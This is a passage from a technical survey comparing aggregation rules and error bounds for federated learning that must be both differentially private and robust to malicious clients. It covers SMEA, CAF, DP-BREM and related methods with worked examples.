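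The heterogeneity term comes from two situations that look the same to the server. Let n = 100 and f = 10, with 90 clients holding the value x and 10 holding −x. If the ten are malicious, the right answer is x. If they are honest clients with unusual data, and ten of the clients holding x are malicious, the right answer is the honest average, (80x − 10x)/90, or about 0.78x. The server receives the same messages either way, so its answer must be wrong by at least 0.11x in one of the two cases.

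The argument for the interaction term starts with one client, say a hospital, that holds an arbitrary mixture of +1s and −1s. Another n − f − 1 clients hold only +1s, and the remaining f hold only −1s. Again the server cannot tell whether the clients with only −1s are attackers or an honest minority. Allouah and colleagues show that an algorithm with error ρ in both cases must estimate the hospital's own average with a squared error of at most about (n/f)·ρ. But the hospital's messages are private, so nobody can estimate that average with a squared error much below 1/(ε²m²), and ρ must therefore be at least about (f/n)/(ε²m²). The number of parameters does not appear in this bound because the argument uses only a single number per record.

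### An algorithm that reaches the bound

Allouah and colleagues also designed an algorithm whose error matches the bound, except for an extra factor of ln(1/δ) in the privacy term. Each client adds noise as in DP-SGD and sends its momentum to the server. The server picks the group of n − f momentum vectors with the smallest variance along the group's most variable direction, then averages that group. The error guarantee holds for smooth, strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The guarantee allows any ε up to ln(1/δ), or about 11.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so it covers realistic privacy levels, which the lower bound does not.

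Neither the batch size, which was important in the 2021 analysis, nor the number of rounds T appears in this result. Averaging over T rounds divides the variance of the noise by T, but to keep the same total ε, clients have to make the variance in each round about T times larger, so the two effects cancel. Smaller batches give each record more weight in a gradient but include it less often, which cancels in a similar way.

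For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, the paper proves only that training reaches a model with a fairly small gradient, and it gives no matching lower bound.

### A worked example

Suppose that 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, each hold 100,000 records and train a model with 10,000 parameters at a total ε of 0.005. The table gives each term without constants or logarithmic factors. Its last column assumes a rule whose guarantee has an extra factor of d in the interaction term.

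| Source of error | Optimal rule | Rule that adds a factor d |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Interaction | 0.0000004 | 0.004 |
| Heterogeneity, if G = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Heterogeneity, if G = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

These are squared errors. If the records have length 1, a value of 0.0004 means the estimate is about 0.02 from the true average, and 0.1 means it is about 0.32 away.

The interaction adds a thousandth as much error as privacy alone under the optimal rule, and ten times as much with the extra factor of d. If G = 1, heterogeneity dominates and the worse rule raises the total error by only about 4%. If G = 0.1, the worse rule makes the total nearly four times as large. A consortium whose members hold similar data would therefore benefit most from a better aggregation rule.

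The theorem proves little about the interaction when clients' data are so similar, because it requires G to be at least 1. The interaction term can then exceed the heterogeneity term only if εm is below 1, and in the example εm is 500. The bound of Cheu and colleagues for one-bit answers is better evidence for similar clients. When the bound is squared for comparison, its interaction term is (f/n)²/ε², which is f/n times what the formula of Allouah and colleagues would give for one record per client.

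As with randomised response, adding clients does not reduce the attackers' contribution if the malicious share stays the same. Doubling the number of clients halves only the privacy term, while doubling the records per client cuts both the privacy and interaction terms to a quarter. Neither change reduces the accuracy lost to heterogeneity.

### Why common rules can cost so much more

The difference arises because the noise vector is very long but small along any one direction, which also makes noisy updates hard to compare. If the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation s, the variance of the honest updates summed over all d coordinates is about ds². The variance in their most variable direction is only about s²(1 + d/n), ignoring constants. In the example, these are 10,000s² and 101s².

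The optimal rule has a squared error of at most about f/n times the smaller figure, or (f/n)s² + (f/n)·ds²/n. The second term is never larger than ds²/n, the error that the noise would cause in a plain average with no attackers. The privacy term already includes that error, so the only additional error is (f/n)s². This is f/d times the error due to privacy, so it is small whenever the model has many more parameters than there are malicious clients.

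The available guarantees for the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) depend on the total variance. They allow an error of about (f/n)·ds², which is f times the error that privacy adds. This is an upper bound, so a real attack may do less damage.

Even under the optimal rule, the interaction reduces accuracy more than privacy alone does if f is larger than d. That could happen when a very large population of phones fits a model with only a few parameters, but hardly ever when organisations train a neural network together.

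### The gap between training and test error

These bounds all concern the loss on the honest clients' own records. The loss on new data also depends on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's expected loss on new data and its loss on the training data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, proved that when some clients are malicious, adding noise narrows this gap only if privacy is strong. Under weak privacy, more noise can widen the gap, even though differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one record.

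They measured how much the expected loss on any input can change when one honest record is replaced by another. The gap cannot be larger than this change. For convex losses and the algorithm of Allouah and colleagues without momentum, they showed that the change is at most proportional to

1/((n−f)m) + √κ · [1 + (s/C) · √(1 + d/(n−f))],

where κ is of order f/n for the optimal rule. Without attackers, κ is zero and the noise has no effect on this bound. With attackers, the bound grows in proportion to the noise.

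In the smallest setting of their main synthetic experiment (six honest clients with 200 records each, 50 parameters and 600 rounds), the noise raises the part in square brackets from 1 to about 1.13. Eight times as much noise raises it to about 2.06, so the attackers' contribution to the bound nearly doubles.

A matching lower bound shows that, when privacy is weak, the change is this sensitive to noise for at least one convex problem and attack. The proof assumes that the number of parameters grows in step with the number of honest clients, so it doesn't directly cover a large neural network trained by a few organisations.

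When privacy is strong and the loss is bounded, a simpler bound applies. The gap for an (ε, δ)-private algorithm is at most (e^ε − 1 + δ) times the maximum loss. This is about 10.5% of the maximum loss at ε = 0.1 and about 1% at ε = 0.01. Above ε ≈ 0.69, the bound exceeds the maximum loss and is no longer informative.

### Attackers who test for a record

The lower bound relies on membership inference. In the attack that Boudou and colleagues construct, malicious clients behave inconspicuously at first and collect the noisy gradients from honest clients. They know every honest record except one, and they run a statistical test for whether a particular record is in the training data. If the test is positive, they send vectors that push the model in a harmful direction while staying within the spread that the robust rule tolerates. The final model then depends heavily on whether one person's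 record was present.

The effect is the probability that the test succeeds multiplied by the damage that follows. More noise scatters honest updates more widely, so the robust rule has to tolerate vectors farther out and the damage grows. But noise also makes the test less reliable. Under weak privacy, the test still succeeds often enough for the growing damage to outweigh the drop in reliability. Under strong privacy, its chance of success falls in proportion to ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. The loss has a maximum, which limits the damage, so the product eventually shrinks towards zero.

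This attacker can read every message between the server and the honest clients, and it knows all but one of those clients' records. Worst-case privacy analysis normally assumes an attacker has this much information, but a malicious hospital in a real consortium would have much less.

### The experiments and realistic privacy levels

Boudou and colleagues tested the prediction with seven clients, one of them malicious in most runs. They used so few clients because the optimal aggregation rule is slow to compute. Each honest client had 200 records. They trained simple linear classifiers on synthetic data and MNIST, and a small neural network on CIFAR-10. They varied the noise by a factor of 256, which by their formula gives ε from about 27 down to about 0.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

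On all three datasets, the average gap first widened and then narrowed as the noise increased. The results for the linear classifiers followed the theory closely, while those for CIFAR-10 were harder to interpret. In further tests on the synthetic data, the gap was larger when clients' data differed more, and it rose sharply when three of the seven clients were malicious. Under weak privacy, models with more parameters also had larger gaps, though not in the proportion the formula predicts. Individual runs varied so much that the pattern became clear only after averaging over many datasets and random seeds.

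The malicious clients in these experiments used a standard attack rather than the membership test. In each round, the attack searches for the most damaging vector that the robust rule will still accept. The gap therefore rises and falls under a standard attack too, but the experiments do not establish that membership inference causes this pattern.

A model can have a narrow gap between its training error and its error on new data and still be inaccurate. For example, a classifier that is wrong on 5% of its training data and 15% of new data has a gap of 10 points, while one that has learned almost nothing might be wrong on 88% of both and have no gap. Strong privacy moves a model towards the second outcome, because the privacy and interaction terms in the training error grow with 1/ε². In the experiments, raising the noise from the level at about ε = 3.4 to the highest level, at about ε =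 0.1, multiplies both terms by roughly 1,000.

Boudou and colleagues conclude that practical privacy budgets usually fall in the weak regime, where noise worsens both the training error and the gap. The theory does not give an exact threshold, but the values of ε up to 10 that practitioners often accept are well above the range in which the strong-privacy bound is informative. They therefore suggest assuming that attackers can do less, for example by using cryptography to restrict malicious clients or by letting honest clients share secret randomness so that some of their noise cancels.

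## Which aggregation rules still work on noisy updates?

The rules with the best proven accuracy on noisy updates find the direction in which the updates vary most. Privacy noise adds far less variance in any one direction than in total, so attackers can distort the result less under these rules. The first such rule was too slow for more than a few clients, but a filter published in 2025 runs quickly and gives nearly the same guarantee. Other designs send only the signs of the updates, test whether an update contains the right kind of noise, or clip differences between updates, but their guarantees are weaker.

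### Total variance and the worst direction

The known guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean depend on the total variance of the honest updates. A stricter guarantee limits how far a rule's output x̂ can be from the honest average x̄:

‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ κ · λ_max,

where λ_max is the variance of the honest updates in their most variable direction and κ is a constant that should be about f/n. The server does not know which clients are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group of n − f updates.

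Ninety honest updates can differ from their average in only 89 independent directions. In a model with a million parameters, privacy noise spreads about evenly across these directions, so the one with the most variance has about a ninetieth of the total.

The stricter guarantee is therefore about 90 times better here. This factor cannot exceed the number of honest clients minus one, although papers often give it as up to d. A consortium with six honest members would gain a factor of at most five.

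### Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging

In 2023, Allouah and colleagues introduced an optimal rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). For every possible group of n − f updates, the server computes the covariance matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is the variance in the direction where the group varies most. It then averages the updates in the group for which this eigenvalue is smallest.

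Suppose that four honest clients send the updates (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose average is (0, 0), and a malicious client sends (2, 0). With f = 1, there are five possible groups of four updates.

| Update left out | Total variance | Variance in the worst direction | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), malicious | 2.00 | 1.00 | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | 1.88 | 1.44 | (0.75, 0.25) |
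| (−1, 1) | 1.88 | 1.44 | (0.75, −0.25) |
| (1, 1) | 2.38 | 1.72 | (0.25, −0.25) |
| (1, −1) | 2.38 | 1.72 | (0.25, 0.25) |

SMEA leaves out the malicious update and returns the honest average, because the attacker adds variance in only one direction while the honest updates spread evenly in both, as noise does. A rule that minimised total variance would keep the malicious update and discard an honest one. Krum would do worse and return the malicious update, (2, 0), because that vector has the closest neighbours.

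SMEA satisfies the stricter guarantee with

κ = (4f/(n − f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))²,

which is about 0.56 for 10 malicious clients out of 100. It needs to know an upper limit on f but nothing about how the honest updates are distributed.

Its drawback is the number of groups it has to check. There are 15,504 ways to leave out 5 clients of 20, and about 17 trillion ways to leave out 10 of 100. At a million groups per second, one training round with 100 clients would take about 200 days. The stated running time also includes a factor of d³ for computing each group's eigenvalue. A server can avoid that factor by working with the inner products between pairs of updates, but it still has to check every group.

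### A faster filter

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, replaced the search with a filter that gradually reduces the weight of suspicious updates. They call it the covariance bound-agnostic filter, or CAF, and designed it for CAFCOR, a training method in which clients share secret randomness. CAF also works when clients add independent noise. It proceeds as follows:

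1. Give every update a weight of 1.
2. If the weights add up to less than n − 2f, stop and return the best average recorded so far.
3. Compute the weighted average and the weighted covariance matrix.
4. Find the direction in which the weighted updates vary most, and the variance along it.
5. If this variance is the lowest so far, record the current weighted average as the best.
6. Measure each update's squared distance from the average along that direction.
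7. Divide each squared distance by the largest one, subtract the result from 1, and multiply the update's weight by the answer. Then return to step 2.

Step 7 gives the update farthest out a weight of zero, so the filter needs at most about 2f passes. This limit holds only if the filter ignores updates whose weight is already zero, but the published pseudocode takes the largest distance over all updates.

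Suppose the malicious client in the example sends (6, 0) instead. The plain average is (1.2, 0), and the updates vary most along the horizontal axis. The first pass reduces the malicious update's weight to 0, the weights of the two honest updates on the left to 0.79, and the weights of the two on the right to 0.998. In the second pass, the weighted average is (0.12, 0) and the variance is much lower, and the filter returns this average.

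When the malicious update is the subtler (2, 0), the weights fall below the limit after one pass, and CAF returns the plain average, (0.4, 0). This is worse than SMEA's answer but well within the guarantee, which allows an error of up to 1.63 in this example. CAF's κ is always 1.5 times SMEA's.

If the server builds the full covariance matrix, it needs on the order of f(nd² + d³) steps. For the network of 431,080 parameters in the 2025 experiments, that matrix would have 186 billion entries. The researchers instead used the power method, which finds the direction of greatest variance by repeated multiplication without storing the matrix. This reduces the number of steps to about fnd·log d, or roughly 6 billion for 100 clients with 10 attackers, ignoring constant factors.

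Earlier filters of this kind required an upper bound on the variance of honest updates. This bound may be unknown, and Allouah and colleagues point out that revealing it could compromise privacy.

CAF was compared with five other rules on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 10 honest clients and up to five malicious ones. In the main results, CAF reached about 90% accuracy when attackers trained on false labels, almost the same as without an attack. The median, trimmed mean and geometric median barely exceeded 50% at best. When attackers reversed the sign of their updates, CAF reached nearly 80%. Multi-Krum matched it in one setting but did much worse in others.

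The comparison used central privacy with a record-level ε of 13.7, so it supports CAF as a robust rule but is weaker evidence about very noisy updates.

### What momentum adds

Both methods apply their rule to each client's momentum instead of its latest gradient. In each round, attackers can shift the result by an amount that depends on the spread of the honest vectors, and these shifts add up if they are always in the same direction. With β = 0.99, momentum reduces the noise in each vector by a factor of about 14, so the attackers' total shift falls by up to the same factor.

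Momentum spreads each draw of the honest clients' noise over roughly a hundred rounds, but all of that noise eventually reaches the model.

A longer average also requires the model to change more slowly. At β = 0.99, the gradients in the momentum are on average 99 rounds old, and they stay relevant only if the model has changed little since then. The convergence theorem for neural networks sets β = 1 − 24Lγ, where γ is the learning rate and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. With β = 0.99, the learning rate is a hundredth of the largest that the theorem allows.

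Training for longer does not solve this problem, because each round then needs more noise to keep the same total ε. Momentum cannot average out lasting differences between clients' data. SMEA and CAF limit the effect of these differences, because heterogeneity affects their error only through the direction in which clients' updates differ most.

### Sending noisy signs

A server can also limit attackers by accepting very little information from each client. In Zhu and Ling's *Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation* (2022), every client keeps its own copy of the model and, for each parameter, reports only whether the server's value is above or below its own. The server moves the parameter a small fixed distance for each report. In their MNIST test, one client could move a parameter by at most 0.0001 per round, whatever it sent.

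For privacy, the client either flips each sign at random, as in randomised response, or adds Gaussian noise to the difference before taking its sign. If q is the probability of a flipped sign, the remaining error is at most of order

w² · [f² + q²(n − f)²],

where w is the strength of the pull between the clients' models and the server's. The proof assumes bounded gradients and losses that become convex after adding a multiple of the squared length of the parameters. It covers a relaxed version of the training problem, in which the clients' models may differ from the server's.

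Zhu and Ling emphasise that attackers and privacy contribute separate terms to this bound. The privacy term can be much larger than the attacker term. With 27 honest clients, 3 malicious ones and ε = 0.2, the privacy term is about 150 and the attacker term is 9.

The bound also doesn't show how much influence attackers gain by skipping the randomisation. At ε = 0.2, an honest client reports the correct sign 55% of the time and the wrong one 45%, so its report counts for a tenth of a vote on average. Even if all 27 honest clients agree about a parameter, their reports add up to about 2.7 votes on average, and three attackers casting full votes can outvote them.

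The main experiments did not test this. They used 30 clients with 3 attackers on MNIST and 20 clients with 2 attackers on CIFAR-10, at ε values of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.38. In one attack, malicious clients sent huge random vectors, which act as random votes when only the signs are counted. In the other, they copied an honest client. The sign method performed about as well as it did without privacy noise. When clients held different data, the geometric median nearly failed under the copying attack, while the sign method still trained an acceptable model.

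The privacy guarantee is the main weakness, because the stated ε covers only one round and the CIFAR-10 run made 80 passes over the data. Allouah and colleagues criticise this line of work for its per-round guarantees and loose error bounds.

Even for one round, the proof for random flipping covers only one sign, but the CIFAR-10 model sends about 368,000. If one record could affect all of them, a guarantee of 0.2 per sign would allow a total privacy loss of more than 70,000.

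The proof for Gaussian noise has a similar gap. It treats the sum of the changes over all parameters as roughly equal to the length of the change vector, but the sum can be about 600 times larger. The standard Gaussian theorem still applies, because taking signs cannot weaken the noisy vector's privacy guarantee. If the stated ε is below 1, the theorem guarantees it for each round with the prescribed noise and sensitivity, but with δ ≈ 0.0004 instead of the claimed zero.

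### Testing whether the noise looks right

Noise can also help a server detect attackers, because the server knows what the noise should look like. *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (Xiang et al., 2023) uses small batches so that noise makes up nearly all of each honest update. The server then checks two properties.

The first test checks the length of each update. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the squared length of an honest update should be close to σ²d, with a standard deviation of σ²√(2d). With a million parameters and σ = 0.05, the squared length should be about 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. An honest signal of length 1 adds about 1, which is too little to fail the test. A malicious client that sends a signal of length 1 without noise fails because its update has a squared length of only 1.

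The second check is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of the update's coordinates with a bell curve. It catches a client that reaches the right length by putting an enormous value in a single coordinate.

Neither check depends on which value belongs to which parameter. An attacker who wants to push half the parameters up and half down, all equally hard, can draw genuine Gaussian noise and then give each value the harmful sign. The update has the length and distribution the server expects, but it pushes about 40 units in the harmful direction, while an honest signal pushes at most 1. The coordinated attackers described by Li and colleagues should also pass, because their noise looks genuine in each update and cancels only in the sum.

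A second stage of aggregation therefore has to account for the direction of updates. According to *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026), the method relies on a non-private dataset at the server to improve the gradient estimate. This could work well because noise is small along any known direction, but hospitals or banks may have no such data to give the server.

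Islamov and colleagues also report that the convergence analysis covers only one kind of attack, assumes strongly convex losses and gives no explicit error bound. The noise tests can thus reject updates with missing or badly scaled noise using little computation, but they cannot replace a robust aggregation rule.

### Clipping differences between updates

Most of the theory for private robust training assumes that gradients have a maximum length. This assumption is false even for simple quadratic losses, and clipping gradients to enforce a limit can distort training. If a client's gradient has length 10 and the clipping bound is 1, the server receives a vector of length 1.

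Islamov and colleagues avoid this with Byz-Clip21-SGD2M. Each client keeps a momentum vector and a running estimate of it. In each round, the client clips the difference between the two, adds noise and sends the result. The server adds a fraction of each message to its own record for that client, then combines the records with a robust rule. The client adds the same fraction of the clipped difference, without the noise, to its estimate. In the example, if the client and server each added the whole clipped difference, the estimate would reach length 10 after ten rounds, and clipping would then stop distorting the gradient.

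The server's fraction acts as a second momentum. Without it, noise would build up too quickly in the server's records. The server has to store d numbers for every client, and clients have to remember their vectors between rounds, so this approach suits organisations better than phones that join occasionally.

The proof needs only smooth losses and gradient errors that are rarely large. It works with any robust rule whose error depends on total variance, including the median. The guarantee limits the average squared length of the gradient to about Δ₀(R + R^(2/3)), with

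R = √d/(ε√(n − f)) + √(f/n) · √d/ε + √(f/n),

ignoring logarithms and the rule's constant. Δ₀ depends on the starting point and is at least half the squared length of the first gradient. The three parts of R come from privacy, from the interaction and from robustness.

Islamov and colleagues call their analysis essentially tight because it has the same three-part form as the known lower bound. However, their interaction term grows with d, unlike the one in the lower bound.

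The guarantee is also uninformative for realistic models. With 10,000 parameters, 10 malicious clients out of 100 and ε = 0.9, R is about 47, so the guarantee permits a gradient much longer than the one at the start of training. With a tenth of clients malicious, the interaction part stays below 1 only if the model has at most about ten parameters. More records per client would not help, because the analysis does not use random sampling.

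The stated ε is better defined than the sign method's because it covers all rounds of a run and measures the protection of individual records against the server. In the experiments, 20 honest clients trained two small networks on MNIST alongside varying numbers of attackers, who either sent the honest average multiplied by −10 or trained on false labels. The method matched or beat the 2023 momentum algorithm and a simpler clipping method in every setting. The tests used ε between 3 and 23, although the privacy theorem requires ε below 1. The stated ε also covers only one run, not all 30 combinations of learning rate and clipping bound that the researchers tried for each method.

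### Where the trimmed mean breaks down

An operator might apply the trimmed mean to noisy updates because it is fast and widely used. Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, simulated this with synthetic data for a task meant to resemble fraud detection or clinical risk scoring. The class of interest made up 30% of cases. Five of the 20 clients reversed their updates and doubled them. Honest clients clipped their updates to length 3 and added noise with standard deviation 0.6 to each coordinate. The server trimmed 30% of the values at each end.

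The F1 score is more informative than accuracy here, because a model that never detects the class of interest would be about 70% accurate.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack, no noise | 84.1% | 0.722 |
| Plain averaging, attack | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Plain averaging, attack and noise | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean, attack | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Trimmed mean, attack and noise | 65.1% | 0.119 |

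Noise removed most of the benefit of trimming and left the model less accurate than always guessing the majority class. Nayak attributes this to the noise disturbing the order of the values, so that trimming no longer removes the malicious ones. The study did not test noise without an attack, so the drop in accuracy may come partly from the noise alone.

The trimmed mean's advantage over plain averaging narrowed once there was enough noise to bring the stated ε below about 10. That figure greatly overstates the privacy, because the formula assumes that each round includes a client with probability 1/20, but every client takes part in every round. For the noise in the table, the formula gives ε ≈ 9, while standard accounting without sampling gives about 900. Even the highest noise level tested, nine times as strong as the one in the table, corresponds to an ε of nearly 30. In this simulation,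 the trimmed mean therefore lost most of its value long before the noise provided meaningful privacy.

The trimmed mean also stopped tolerating attackers near its trimming limit. Accuracy fell gradually as the malicious share rose above 20%, then collapsed at around 30%. With 20 clients, the server cuts six values from each end, so a seventh attacker can leave a malicious value in the average. An operator therefore needs to trim a larger share from each end than the largest malicious share it expects.

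### Training without a server

In systems with no central server, each client, or agent, sends its noisy model to its neighbours in a network and combines the models it receives. All agents may be curious about the others' data, and some may be malicious. *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (Ye, Zhu and Ling, 2023) showed that the aggregation rule determines how much of the noise remains in the combined model.

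Their error bound multiplies the noise variance by ρ² + χ². Here ρ measures how far an aggregation rule's output can be from a weighted average of the honest neighbours' models, and χ measures how unevenly the honest agents influence one another. Without attackers, both can be zero, and the effect of the noise then fades as the learning rates shrink.

Ye and colleagues compared three rules. The trimmed mean works the same way as it does on a server. In self-centred clipping, an agent limits how far each neighbour's model can be from its own. Iterative outlier scissor (IOS) repeatedly discards the model farthest from the average of those that remain, but always keeps the agent's own.

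The experiment used 12 agents, two of them malicious, to train a linear classifier on MNIST. The record-level ε over all 50,000 rounds was 4.72. Upper limits on ρ² + χ² were 2.06 for the trimmed mean, 2.77 for self-centred clipping and 0.11 for IOS. When the attackers sent a reversed average of the honest models, or shifted that average in the direction opposite to its signs, the trimmed mean and self-centred clipping were unstable without noise and failed with it. IOS performed well in both cases. Under three other attacks, all the rules worked, though noise made them less accurate.

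The pattern was the same with 100 agents, 30 of them malicious. Each honest agent had about 857 records instead of 6,000, so the same noise gave a much weaker privacy guarantee (ε ≈ 53).

These results support the prediction that IOS suffers least from noise, but the full convergence theorem does not cover the tests. The theorem guarantees that the honest agents' models converge only if ρ is below about 0.04 for ten honest agents, while the limit for IOS is 0.33. If every agent can communicate with every other, this condition would require more than 64 honest agents to tolerate a single attacker. Ye and colleagues note that their values of ρ are not necessarily the best possible, so the true requirement may be less strict.

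### Comparing the rules

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. All the designs need a limit on the share of malicious clients, and those with a server assume that it runs the aggregation rule correctly but may try to learn about clients' data from what it receives. The first three errors apply to strongly convex losses when clients add independent noise.

| Rule | Further trust or setup needed | Computing cost per round | Proven error |
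|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | None | nd | d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n)·d/(ε²m²) + (f/n)·dG² at worst |
| SMEA | None | d³ for each possible group of n − f clients | d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n)/(ε²m²) + (f/n)G² |
| CAF | None | fnd | Same as SMEA |
| Noisy signs | Clients keep their own models | nd | w²[f² + q²(n − f)²], for a relaxed problem |
| Noise tests plus second stage | Server holds non-private data | nd for the tests | No explicit bound |
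| Byz-Clip21-SGD2M | Server stores a vector for each client | nd plus the chosen rule | Δ₀(R + R^(2/3)), on the squared gradient |
| IOS without a server | Honest agents form a connected network | fnd for each agent | Proportional to ρ² + χ², if ρ is small enough |

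## Does the conflict remain when a trusted server adds the noise?

Most of the conflict disappears if clients can trust the server with their true updates. The server can compare updates before any noise is added, remove or limit suspicious ones, and add noise only to the result. Malicious clients then can't disguise their updates as privacy noise. However, the noise has to hide the effect of any one record on the result, including its effect on which updates the server keeps. Some robust rules are so sensitive to small changes that they need far more noise than a plain average.

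A trusted server also needs less noise overall. In the earlier example with 100 clients, 100,000 records per client, 10,000 parameters and ε = 0.005, the privacy term in the squared error was 0.0004. A trusted server can treat all 10 million records as one dataset, which reduces the term to d/(ε²n²m²), or 0.000004.

### How far one record can move the result

Gu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the values 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If one value may change by at most 1, the mean can move by at most 1/5, but the median can move by 1, because the 5 is the median and could change to 4.

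With n values, changing one of them by 1 moves the mean by 1/n, so more data makes the mean less sensitive. The median can still move by the full 1, however many values there are. Suppose 51 values are 0 and 50 are 1. Changing one 0 to a 1 moves the median from 0 to 1 but the mean by less than 0.01. In most real datasets, many values lie close to the middle, so the median would hardly move. But differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, so the standard way of setting the noise uses the worst case.

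Krum can be even more sensitive, because a small change can affect which update it selects. The next table shows what happens when the middle value in the list changes from 4.5 to 5.5.

| Rule | Result with 4.5 | Result with 5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| Trimmed mean (one value off each end) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 0.33 |
| Median | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Krum (f = 1) | 3 | 7 | 4 |

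Under record-level privacy, changing one record shifts one client's update by a limited amount. With 100 clients, the mean moves by a hundredth of that shift. The median may move by all of it, so it needs 100 times as much noise as the mean. The trimmed mean is a compromise between the two. With 20 clients and six values trimmed from each end, it moves by at most an eighth of the shift, compared with a twentieth for the mean.

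### How DP-BREM keeps the sensitivity low

DP-BREM, the method of Gu and colleagues, limits attackers without giving up the low sensitivity of an average. It adapts a non-private method called "learning from history". Each round works as follows:

1. Each client draws a random batch, including each of its m records with probability p. It clips every record's gradient to length R, adds the clipped gradients and divides by pm, the expected batch size.
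2. The client updates its momentum, which is 90% the old momentum and 10% the new gradient in the experiments. It sends the momentum to the server without noise.
3. The server subtracts the previous round's noisy aggregate from each client's momentum and clips the difference to length C.
4. The server adds up the clipped differences, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation Rσ to each coordinate, and divides by the number of participating clients.
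5. The server adds the result to the previous aggregate and uses this new aggregate to update the model.

Clipping around the previous aggregate allows a tighter bound than clipping the momentum itself. If an honest momentum vector has length 10 but is a distance of 1 from the previous aggregate, a bound of C = 1 leaves the vector unchanged. As with ordinary norm clipping, one malicious client can move the average by at most C/n per round. Momentum again reduces the scatter among honest vectors.

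The two clipping bounds have different purposes: R limits what one record can do, and C limits what one client can do. Changing one record alters a client's gradient by at most R/(pm). Momentum is a weighted average of gradients, with weights that add up to 1, so it changes by no more than that either. Clipping never moves two vectors farther apart, and two vectors of length at most C differ by at most 2C. The sensitivity of the sum is therefore at most

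min{2C, R/(pm)}.

In the MNIST experiments, each client had 600 records and an expected batch of 30. With the starting values R = 10 and C = 1, the sensitivity is 0.33, the same as without the robust clipping step. DP-BREM therefore needs no extra noise for its robustness. At the stated ε of 3, the noise in each coordinate of the average has a standard deviation of 0.006.

However, the stated ε values are too low. The privacy theorem contains the factor e^(1/(2s²)) − 1, where s is the noise divided by the sensitivity, but the accounting result that Gu and colleagues cite uses e^(1/s²) − 1. Using the cited formula raises the stated ε from 3 to about 4.6 on MNIST and from 4 to about 6.3 on CIFAR-10.

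The proof also reduces the privacy loss by assuming that a record outside the current batch has no effect on the round. But momentum contains gradients from earlier batches, so records in those batches can still affect the round. At a sampling rate of 5%, about 95% of records have appeared in at least one batch after 60 rounds. A more careful proof might recover much of the reduction, since old gradients carry little weight, but the published proof does not establish even the higher ε values.

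### What the DP-BREM experiments found

Gu and colleagues trained image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 100 clients each, and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters, with 400. Clients held different mixes of data, and δ was 10⁻⁶. In one set of tests, they varied the share of malicious clients and kept the stated ε at 3 on MNIST and 4 on the other two datasets. In another, they varied ε and kept the share of malicious clients at 30% on MNIST and 15% on the others.

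The malicious clients used four untargeted attacks. In "a little is enough", they shift their updates slightly, so the updates still blend in with honest ones. In inner-product manipulation, they send the reverse of the average honest update. In label flipping, they train on false labels and enlarge the resulting update. In "manipulating the Byzantine", they search for the largest harmful change likely to escape detection. The attackers estimated honest updates from their own data, which makes them weaker than the worst-case attackers assumed in most theory.

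The experiments compared DP-BREM with five other methods, all with record-level privacy.

| Method | Where the noise enters | Protection against attackers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-FedSGD | Server, after aggregation | Clips each client's gradient | Close to DP-BREM without attacks, but vulnerable to inner-product manipulation and "manipulating the Byzantine" |
| DP-CM | Server, after aggregation | Coordinate-wise median | Inaccurate even without attackers, because the median needs so much noise |
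| DDP-RP | Clients, each adding a share | Checks that every coordinate is within a range | Vulnerable to label flipping |
| DP-RSA | Clients | Counts only the signs | Inaccurate even without attackers, and failed to converge on FEMNIST even without noise |
| DP-LFH | Clients | Same momentum and clipping as DP-BREM | Accuracy fell sharply as the malicious share grew |

DP-BREM generally lost the least accuracy as the number of attackers increased. The main exception was FEMNIST at ε = 2, where DP-FedSGD did better. Gu and colleagues think this is because momentum limits how much the model can learn from each new round, so noise does more harm. The "A little is enough" attack was a weak test when few clients were malicious. With 10% of clients malicious, most methods were more accurate than with none.

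When attackers were present, removing the noise hardly improved DP-BREM's accuracy but greatly improved DP-LFH's. This is good evidence that noise added after aggregation interferes less with robustness. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding noise before or after aggregation, because 100 clients adding noise separately also put ten times as much noise into the sum.

DP-BREM was still quite vulnerable to attack. The next table shows its accuracy on FEMNIST at a stated ε of 4 for different values of the robust clipping bound C.

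| Attack and malicious share | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Inner-product manipulation, 10% | 40.7% | 52.4% | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| Inner-product manipulation, 20% | 6.0% | 30.5% | 43.6% | 39.2% |
| "Manipulating the Byzantine", 10% | 59.1% | 60.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| "Manipulating the Byzantine", 20% | 55.4% | 53.7% | 47.7% | 42.6% |

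A bound of 0.5 was best against "manipulating the Byzantine" when 20% of clients were malicious, but it left the model almost useless under inner-product manipulation. An operator has to choose the bound without knowing which attack to expect. The main experiments started at C = 2, a reasonable compromise.

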